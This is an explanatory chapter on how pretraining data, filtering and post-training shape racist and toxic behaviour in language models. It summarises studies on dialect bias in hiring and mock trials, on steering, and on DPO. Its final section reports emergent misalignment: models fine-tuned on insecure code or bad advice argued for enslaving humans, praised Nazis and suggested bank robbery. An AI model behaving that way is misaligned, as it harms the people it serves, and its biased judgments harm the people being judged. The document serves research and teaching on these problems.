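A filter can remove every slur and leave a stereotype almost intact, because most of the sentences that support the stereotype contain no slurs. Suppose a group's name appears in a million sentences, and 300,000 of them mention crime. If 20,000 of those, and no others, contain a slur, removing every sentence with a slur leaves 280,000 mentions of crime in 980,000 sentences. The share falls from 30% to 28.6%, so a model trained on the remaining text will learn nearly the same association.

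A lower threshold would not reliably help. Each of those sentences may accurately report one trial, and a classifier that scores documents separately cannot detect that there are too many of them. The filter could even strengthen the association if it deletes friendly posts in the group's own dialect more often than crime reports about the group, because the crime reports would then make up a larger share of what remains.

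Dodge and colleagues found such an association in the filtered C4. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". They also asked a question-answering model built on T5 questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Nothing in the text indicated the answer, but the model tended to choose the Arab person for bad qualities and the Jewish person for good ones.

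This doesn't prove that the word counts caused the answers, and the model had further training after C4. But the gap in the text also appeared in reputable sources. It was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, while articles from Al Jazeera had no gap. Choosing different newspapers might therefore reduce this bias, but it may create a bias between another pair of groups.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

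Most chatbots go through further training or other correction after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether filtering is still a good idea when such correction will follow. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on C4 and added posts from 4chan's /pol/, the board whose users had attacked Tay. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that every version had the same amount of ordinary text to learn from, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

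Increasing the share of 4chan text in the training data, up to 20%, made the uncorrected models more toxic but had little effect on their general knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing would score 25%. In versions trained on equal amounts of text, the MMLU score was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.1% with 10%.

The researchers then used probes to test how the models represent toxicity internally. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from a network's internal numbers. They ran 8,960 texts from ToxiGen through each model and trained a separate probe for each of its 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. Each probe learned to predict whether people had rated a text toxic, and was tested on texts left out of its training. With 25% 4chan text in the models' training data,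 average probe accuracy was slightly higher than with none, by about one percentage point. The number of heads with very accurate probes also grew.

The next step, called steering, used the 30 most accurate of those heads. In each one, the researchers found the direction that separated toxic from harmless texts, then shifted the head's numbers towards the harmless side while the model was writing. This changes the output without changing any weights. They also tried telling the models to be respectful. The table compares the version trained without 4chan text with the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

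| Correction | Clean data: ToxiGen | Clean data: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
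| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every correction. Steering helped more as the share of 4chan text rose to 10% and less beyond that, although the steered models with more than 10% were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Preference training, a more common way to correct a chatbot, gave a similar result, with a ToxiGen score of 27.5 for the 10% model and 38.9 for the clean one. The gap was much smaller after fine-tuning on example answers, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

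Comparing the two models at medium or strong steering overstates the advantage of the one trained on 4chan, because those settings damaged it more. Strong steering reduced the probability it typically gave to the correct next token by about 46%, compared with 24% for the clean model. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model's advantage is still large, since weak steering left it less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, with far less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears: medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88.

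### A more distinct idea of toxicity

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If there are *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap, with an absolute cosine similarity of at least

√((*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

Researchers trained a toy network to represent 12 patterns as directions in only four dimensions. With so few dimensions, at least two directions must overlap by 0.43 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. When one kind of pattern was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. Similarly, a model that has seen little toxic text might store toxicity close to something common and harmless, such as slang or talk about minorities. Pushing the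 model away from toxicity would then also push it away from the harmless material.

The probe results in Olmo-1B are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Toxic and harmless texts became slightly easier to tell apart, but this does not show that the direction for toxicity overlapped less with other directions. Medium and strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation because a more separate concept should be easier to suppress without side effects. Perhaps the same steering setting changed that model's internal numbers more.

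The model in this test was also much smaller than those behind current chatbots. DeepSeek's latest model has 1,600 times as many weights and trained on more than a thousand times as much text. A larger network has more dimensions, so rare concepts may need less help to become distinct. C4 had also already been filtered with a blocklist, whereas an ordinary web collection contains a fair amount of abuse. The experiment is therefore a better argument against very strict filtering than for adding text from 4chan. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion of toxic text by testing.

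### Filtering single tokens

The argument for leaving toxic text in the training data also depends on somebody correcting the model later and on that correction lasting. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without steering, in which case the model trained with 4chan data is more offensive than the one trained without it. Offensive behaviour is harder to restore in a model that never learned it.

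Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the strongest recent evidence for this advantage, but they tried to remove medical knowledge, not toxicity. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to keep the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked individual tokens as medical. The researchers then left those tokens out of the loss and, in one version, also replaced them with a blank marker. The rest of the document stayed in the training data, so a page about cooking could lose one sentence about food poisoning and keep its recipes.

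In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion weights, replacing medical tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to using only about 30 times less. Both methods worked better in larger models. Restoring medical knowledge to a filtered model by fine-tuning also took about 13 times as much text as restoring it to a model that was trained normally and then trained to forget it.

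The filtered models were still easy to control. When trained to refuse medical questions, models with replaced tokens refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and still answered other questions. This seems to contradict the 4chan experiment, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to separate words it has learned from words it has not. Toxic sentences are mostly made of ordinary words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so to detect toxicity a model has to recognise how those words are used.

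Token filtering would probably do more against slurs than against stereotypes. It could cut a slur out of a useful history of segregation and leave the rest in place. But in a sentence that calls a group lazy, no single token is offensive, and removing "lazy" everywhere would also remove it from harmless sentences about cats. The filter also needs accurate labels, which are probably harder to get for offensive text than for medical text because people disagree far more about what is offensive. When the researchers deliberately added mistakes to their classifier's labels, the filter quickly became less effective.

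### Rewriting the text instead

A developer can also keep offensive material but present it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models and a classifier to score web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They had another model rewrite the milder harmful passages with an explanation. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the lynching to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into short texts about why such requests are wrong.

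They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this material, then gave them all the same safety training. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, they next fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
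| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse, and adding examples of good behaviour made it better. The requests covered topics such as hacking, fraud and discrimination, so the table does not measure racism directly. Each of the last three rows adds new text to the row before, so it is hard to tell whether the kind or the amount of text mattered more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stories about AI, where adding accounts of well-behaved systems helped more than deleting accounts of bad ones. It still recommends filtering out especially harmful material as well as adding the good accounts.

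### What developers report

Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories use basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to judge what a filter does to racist text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how the company removed duplicates and low-quality text, but a well-written racist page could pass both steps.

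More powerful filters would bring a different risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse safety methods, warns that a classifier can remove whatever its owner considers unwanted, which for a government might include criticism. The effects of filtering can also spread, because developers reuse one another's public datasets without always knowing what is missing. C4's blocklist, originally made to keep rude words out of search suggestions, spread in this way and influenced which dialects several generations of language models learned.

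## What training on approved answers changes and what it leaves

Post-training can teach a language model not to write the racist text it learned in pretraining, by making approved answers more probable and other answers less so. It has greatly reduced open racism in chatbots, but it has done much less to reduce prejudice that appears only when a model judges people by the way they write.

### From example answers to a reward

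Post-training starts by teaching the model to predict example answers, with the same loss as in pretraining. The examples contain no bad replies, so this training makes an insult less probable only by making other replies, such as calm ones, more probable.

Developers then collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator chooses the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a number called its reward. In the usual method, the difference *d* between two rewards predicts the share of people who would choose the higher-scoring answer:

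share = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d*)),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. A difference of 0 means that people are evenly split, a difference of 1 means that 73% prefer the better answer, and a difference of 4.6 means that 99% do.

Reinforcement learning then favours answers with high rewards. On its own, this would push the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, such as flattery. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from their starting values. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty.

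### Why the probability falls but not to zero

Let *p*₀ be the probability that the base model gives an answer, and *p* the probability after training. (Strictly, *p*₀ usually comes from the model that has already learned from the example answers.) Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀),

with both averages taken over the chatbot's own answers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires reward − β ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀) to be the same for every answer, which means that

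*p* is proportional to *p*₀ × exp(reward ÷ β).

Suppose that a hostile reply has a base probability of 1%, that its reward is 1 lower than every other reply's, and that β is 0.2. Training divides the odds of the hostile reply by exp(5), or about 148, so its probability falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 14,700. No finite reward can bring the probability to zero, because the formula multiplies the base probability by a positive number.

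The result depends on the base probability and on how clearly people prefer the alternative. These invented cases all use a β of 0.2.

| Reply | Base probability | People who prefer the alternative | Difference in reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult after an ordinary question | 1% | 73% | 1 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Insult in a hostile thread | 50% | 73% | 1 | 1 in 150 |
| Polite stereotype that a few annotators notice | 1% | 52.5% | 0.1 | 1 in 160 |
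| Polite stereotype that nobody notices | 1% | 50% | 0 | 1 in 100 |

After the same training, an insult is still 100 times as likely in a hostile thread as after an ordinary question, which makes a chatbot harder to control on a social network. The training also doesn't correct stereotypes that annotators don't notice.

The calculation assumes that all the other replies have equal rewards and that training reaches the exact maximum for every request. Real training covers a limited sample of requests and stops before reaching that maximum. But annotators may reject insults far more consistently than in the example. If 99% of them rejected the hostile reply, the formula would reduce its probability to about one in a trillion. Real chatbots fail much more often than that, probably because training did not cover some requests well.

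A smaller penalty would make the hostile reply rarer. With a β of 0.1, it would appear about once in 2.2 million answers. But training could also push the chatbot further towards answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the base model. In theory, it leads to the same optimum as training with a reward model.

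### What stays inside the network

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what preference training changes in a medium-sized GPT-2. The researchers first identified components that promote offensive words, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21 on openings chosen to provoke extreme text. The toxic components were almost unchanged, but small adjustments throughout the network made the model use them less. The model therefore kept the ability to write abuse, and the researchers could bring that behaviour back.

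Routing around these components is only part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the more recent Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They took each model as it was before DPO and gave its 256 most toxic units the activity levels they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. About half of the units moved away from toxicity and the other half towards it, but the net effect was to reduce it.

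In both studies, the weights hardly changed, as expected from training that penalises distance from the base model. The training was short and dealt only with toxicity, so a commercial assistant's much longer post-training may change the weights more. But the results help explain why a correction can fail in an unusual context, and why further training, sometimes on data unrelated to race or rudeness, can undo it.

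### The same statement in two dialects

Preference training can only correct what annotators or the reward model mark down. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested a prejudice that annotators could easily miss. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker.

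The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. One version began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be", which never mentioned race, and measured the probability the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". Because real speakers of the two dialects differ in their topics as well as their grammar, the researchers also compared unrelated tweets and got similar results.

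The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. For the older models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5), the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any the studies had recorded in people. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, most of the models described them more positively than people had in any of those studies.

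Hofmann and colleagues then had the models make decisions about the writers. The models linked writers of standard English more strongly with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and writers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The models also decided imaginary trials in which the only evidence was one text by the defendant.

| Decision | African American English | Standard English |
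|---|---|---|
| Convict the defendant of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a convicted murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The difference between the columns shows that the writer's dialect alone could change a serious decision. This difference matters more than the percentages themselves, which mean little because no court decides cases this way. Further tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors indicated that a general bias against non-standard English does not adequately explain the results. Each of the eight features of African American English that the researchers tested, such as "finna" for "about to", evoked the stereotypes by itself.

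Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, to see what preference training had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt racism fell sharply, but covert racism changed only slightly, and that change could be due to chance. The two models differed in more than preference training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

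Hofmann and colleagues think that developers missed covert racism because people generally recognise racist statements but not prejudice against a dialect. Common collections of human preferences contained no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard English equally. Reward models may worsen this prejudice. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American English, and frequently gave these texts lower rewards than equivalent ones in standard English. With a β of 0.2, lowering a reply's reward by only 0.1 cuts its odds by 39%.

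### Newer models and the dialect test

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 that Hofmann and colleagues tested are now old, but several later studies have repeated the comparison. The broadest is by Törnberg, who also gave a dialect test to the 19 models from his experiment with names, including GPT-5. He wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in both dialects, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

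| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the writer self-disciplined? | −15 points | 16 of 19 |
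| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The answers about tone are the weakest evidence of prejudice, since many employers expect standard English in an application and the answers may reflect that convention. The answers about intelligence and anger are harder to defend, because the two versions had the same content. Törnberg put several features of the dialect into his texts, so the gaps may be smaller for people who use only a few of those features.

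Comparing people directly can make the prejudice stronger. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann's team had used and had three models rate them on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. They showed the models either one tweet at a time or both versions together. Showing both together increased the average effect size by 52% for DeepSeek-V3, and the gap also grew for most traits in GPT-4o mini and the small Llama 3.1. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants asks for this kind of comparison, so tests that show one text at a time may underestimate the harm.

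*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest study, with 15 pairs of sentences, and its results varied the most between models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between "software engineer" and "janitor", it chose "janitor" for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English and eight of the 15 writers of standard English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference in the jobs they chose, although both used "lazy" more often for writers of African American English. The forced choice exaggerates the problem, because a sentence about being tired after work gives no evidence for either job and a sensible assistant would decline to guess. Still, the result for Claude shows that a well-known commercial assistant can have a larger gap between dialects than a small model.

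The problem extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations of models, traits and tests. The models' outputs reflected people's prejudices about dialect speakers, including the favourable view that they are friendly.

### Names and hiring

Post-training has been much more successful against discrimination by name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white.

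GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at large American companies. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or sex.

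Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, but they could not confirm this because they did not test base models and only one of their models dates from 2023. Törnberg suspects that developers trained mainly against the kind of discrimination that outsiders test for. That would also explain why his models rated Black names as more hireable but marked down the dialect, since prejudice against a dialect is harder to notice.

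Favouring Black applicants is also unequal treatment, and the bias can grow in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave the models details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, and asking the models to be unbiased no longer solved the problem. The researchers got better results by finding the directions for race and sex in the models' internal numbers and neutralising them.

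### When a model does not notice race

Removing information about race can also do harm. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's post-trained version. They asked each model directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words. They also tested each model indirectly by having it match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

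| Biased answers | Base model | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect matching | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the model's agreement with the stereotypes but strengthened the indirect associations. The researchers found that, in the indirect test, the post-trained model tended to represent "black" and "white" as colours, while the base model represented them as both colours and races. When they used names that clearly suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the share of biased answers fell to 38.5%, so the model leaned slightly against the stereotypes.

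The 91.4% is therefore a doubtful measure of racism. English links the colour black with guilt and bad luck in many phrases, and the model gave almost the same answers when the prompt explicitly identified the words as colours. But adding a racial meaning to the internal numbers of a smaller Llama model reduced the biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports the explanation that post-training makes a model's answers about race more cautious, but that this caution has no effect when the model does not process a prompt as being about race.

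The same explanation fits the hiring results. A distinctive name makes race obvious, so the learned caution takes effect and may overshoot, and neutralising the racial information brings the decisions closer to equality. The explanation fits dialect less well, because telling a model that a text is in African American English doesn't reliably reduce the prejudice, as it should if recognition were enough. Kondapally and colleagues found that this label increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when they compared texts side by side, but made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased when they saw one text at a time. In the German study, naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing the model text written in it. Perhaps post-training includes many lessons about race and few about dialects, so the name of a dialect brings out the stereotype without the caution.

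Kondapally and colleagues also tried to teach equal treatment directly by fine-tuning Llama to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given the standard English version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the gap in scores narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. The results were even less consistent for tweets shown together, so training for fairness in one kind of task did not reliably carry over to another.

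### Better answers in English than in Persian

Post-training can also work less well in some languages. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian. It collected 800 answers. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas more reliably in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*, published that July.

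The clearest example is a question that used a Persian insult to ask whether the United States had behaved in a "Jewlike" way towards Iran. The Persian answers mostly discussed international relations and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Other questions are weaker tests of prejudice. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, the chatbots gave vaguer answers in Persian, but a vague answer about a government is not necessarily hostile to Jews. The ADL also judged the answers itself, and it has a strong interest in the subject.

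Several things could cause such a gap. Persian web text may make the base model more likely to produce antisemitic claims, and annotators who do not know Persian cannot mark down a Persian insult. Searches in the two languages return different pages. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, so its Persian answers may have relied more on what it had learned in training. A low rate of offensive answers in English is therefore weak evidence about how the chatbot behaves in another language.

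### Discrimination that changes form

Toxicity scores can improve while unequal treatment continues. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) studied gender, not race. They collected 450,000 continuations of openings such as "Women can" from 15 OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and used a program to group them by topic. Groups of texts about sexual violence were common in GPT-2 and early versions of GPT-3 but had disappeared by GPT-4.

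Wyer and colleagues argue that the discrimination had changed form. One group of 1,997 GPT-5 texts about men discussed breast cancer. Of 10,000 continuations about men, 701 named the disease, while none of the 10,000 about women did. Three classifiers found nothing offensive in the group, because each text was harmless by itself and the difference appeared only when the texts about men were compared with those about women.

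This example is weaker evidence of discrimination than the researchers suggest. Writers tend to mention what is unusual, as in "male nurse", and "men can get breast cancer" is a useful reminder because most patients are women. A model that continues "Men can" in this way may have learned that habit. The models' refusals are another sign of unequal treatment that a toxicity score would miss. With no system prompt, GPT-5 declined to continue 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men.

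### Models that correct their own answers

Newer methods use the model itself to find and correct offensive text, which reduces the need for annotators. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) first had each model list words and phrases as warning signs of toxicity in its own writing. When one of these appeared in an answer, the model checked whether the sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The two versions formed a pair for DPO, with the rewritten sentence as the preferred answer.

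The researchers tested the models on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly slur-free hateful statements. The table gives the share of replies that Perspective API scored above 0.5.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% |

All four models had already gone through ordinary post-training, and the extra step achieved a large further reduction. The models were small and the prompts were meant to provoke them, so the original rates are a poor guide to everyday use of a leading chatbot. The worst replies hardly improved, and each model still produced at least one reply with a score above 0.9 after the training. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, which may have made the method look more effective than it would be on other kinds of abuse.

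A model can rewrite only what it recognises as offensive, so this method works better on hateful statements than on a lower rating for a job applicant. Ullasci and colleagues got around this partly by asking more specific questions. One copy of a model answered, another checked the answer for conclusions based on stereotypes, and another revised it. This reduced the difference between the dialects in all three models, while step-by-step reasoning worked well mainly for Claude Haiku. However, an automatic judge scored the answers, and it may have some of the prejudices it was meant to detect. The procedure also needs at least three model runs for each answer. The association stays in the weights, so the prejudice can return whenever an operator leaves out the extra steps.

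## Hostile behaviour that follows from unrelated training data

Further training can partly undo post-training, even when a filter would remove almost none of the new data. Researchers have made chatbots more hostile or more willing to do harm by training them on popular social media posts and on computer code with security flaws. Under narrower conditions, a model can also pick up a trait from another model by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated.

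### Short, popular posts from X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial posts damage a language model. They drew two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public posts on X. One set had posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control set had posts of more than 100 tokens with none.

The researchers continued pretraining four existing assistants (Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models) on one set, the other or a mixture of both. They then fine-tuned every version and the original models on the same 5,000 example answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100.

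| Score | Original model | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, AdvBench requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Risk, HH-RLHF requests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

For the first two rows, GPT-4o rated how harmful the model's answers to dangerous requests were. The other scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire about what to do in everyday situations. A model that picks the callous option there will not necessarily insult a user, and the study did not count insults or racist answers.

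Training on the control posts alone produced about half of the rise in psychopathy, so that half had nothing to do with popularity or brevity. The scores also did not rise evenly with the share of popular posts. A model trained on equal amounts of both sets scored 29.4 for psychopathy, less than one trained on the control posts alone, but its AdvBench risk was already 89.0. Psychopathy scores barely changed in the other three models. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, the score was 0.3 after the control posts and 1.1 after the popular ones.

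The safety scores are more convincing, and brevity seems to explain most of the damage. When the two sets differed only in length, the AdvBench risk was 61.2 after training on long posts and 89.8 after training on short ones. When they differed only in popularity, the risk scores were 64.8 and 71.2. Perhaps a model trained on short posts answers immediately, without the caution it had learned. In school science tests, the same training made the model leave out its reasoning far more often.

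The popular posts were also slightly more hostile than the control posts. A classifier gave them an average toxicity of 0.052, compared with 0.031, and they scored higher for anger and insults. Averages this low mean that most of the posts were harmless, but a few abusive ones could have contributed to the result.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training the model on ten times as many example answers as posts, or 4.8 times as many tokens. The AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points above the original model's. These examples taught the model to follow instructions in general, so training aimed at safety might have repaired more.

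### From insecure code to hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It argued for enslaving humans, gave malicious advice and praised leading Nazis. Researchers call such answers misaligned, which here means that they show an intention to harm or control people, or promote illegal or unethical acts.

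According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Chinese programming model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests presented as teaching material. The hostility therefore depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it, not on the flaws alone.

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and all the copies became misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting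 money. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the answers in the dataset are bad. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, and when three-quarters of the code was insecure. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary version, so the fine-tuning does more than weaken learned refusals.

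*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful later replication because it tested four downloadable models in the same way. The training answers gave subtly harmful advice, and the creators of those answers had removed anything openly harmful. After training, each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each.

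| Model | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful legal advice | Trained on harmful security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. No model exceeded 0.4% after training on good advice in the same subjects, so the quality of the advice made the difference, rather than the subject or fine-tuning itself.

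The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since researchers chose the questions to invite bad answers. Vetter and colleagues cite a critique that this test is unrealistic and sensitive to small design choices, such as the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They also cite a study in which two people agreed with an automatic judge on 91% and 93% of answers, so the hostile answers are probably real even if their exact frequency is uncertain.

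The calculation of how post-training changes an answer's probability does not predict this behaviour, because it treats each request separately and these models changed their answers to requests that were not in the training data.

### A character learned from human writing

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model writes as. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, including heroes, villains, doctors and internet trolls. Post-training makes one helpful character much more probable than the rest, and fine-tuning on harmful answers then makes a worse one more probable. A system prompt can also bring out such a character temporarily, as Grok's restored instructions did, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the effect persists.

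An invented example shows why the reason for a request matters. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to a helpful writer and 0.1% to a malicious one. Half of the malicious writer's programs have a hidden flaw, compared with 1% of the helpful writer's. One flawed program multiplies the odds of a malicious writer by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%, and a second raises it to about 71%. If a teacher had asked for the flaw, both writers would supply it equally often, and the odds would not change.

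Training does not literally perform this calculation. A model can also lower its loss by learning to write flawed code and changing nothing else, which may be why most answers in the replication were not misaligned.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the features before and after the harmful fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that had become most active, and steered the model with each one. Ten of them had the strongest control over misaligned answers.

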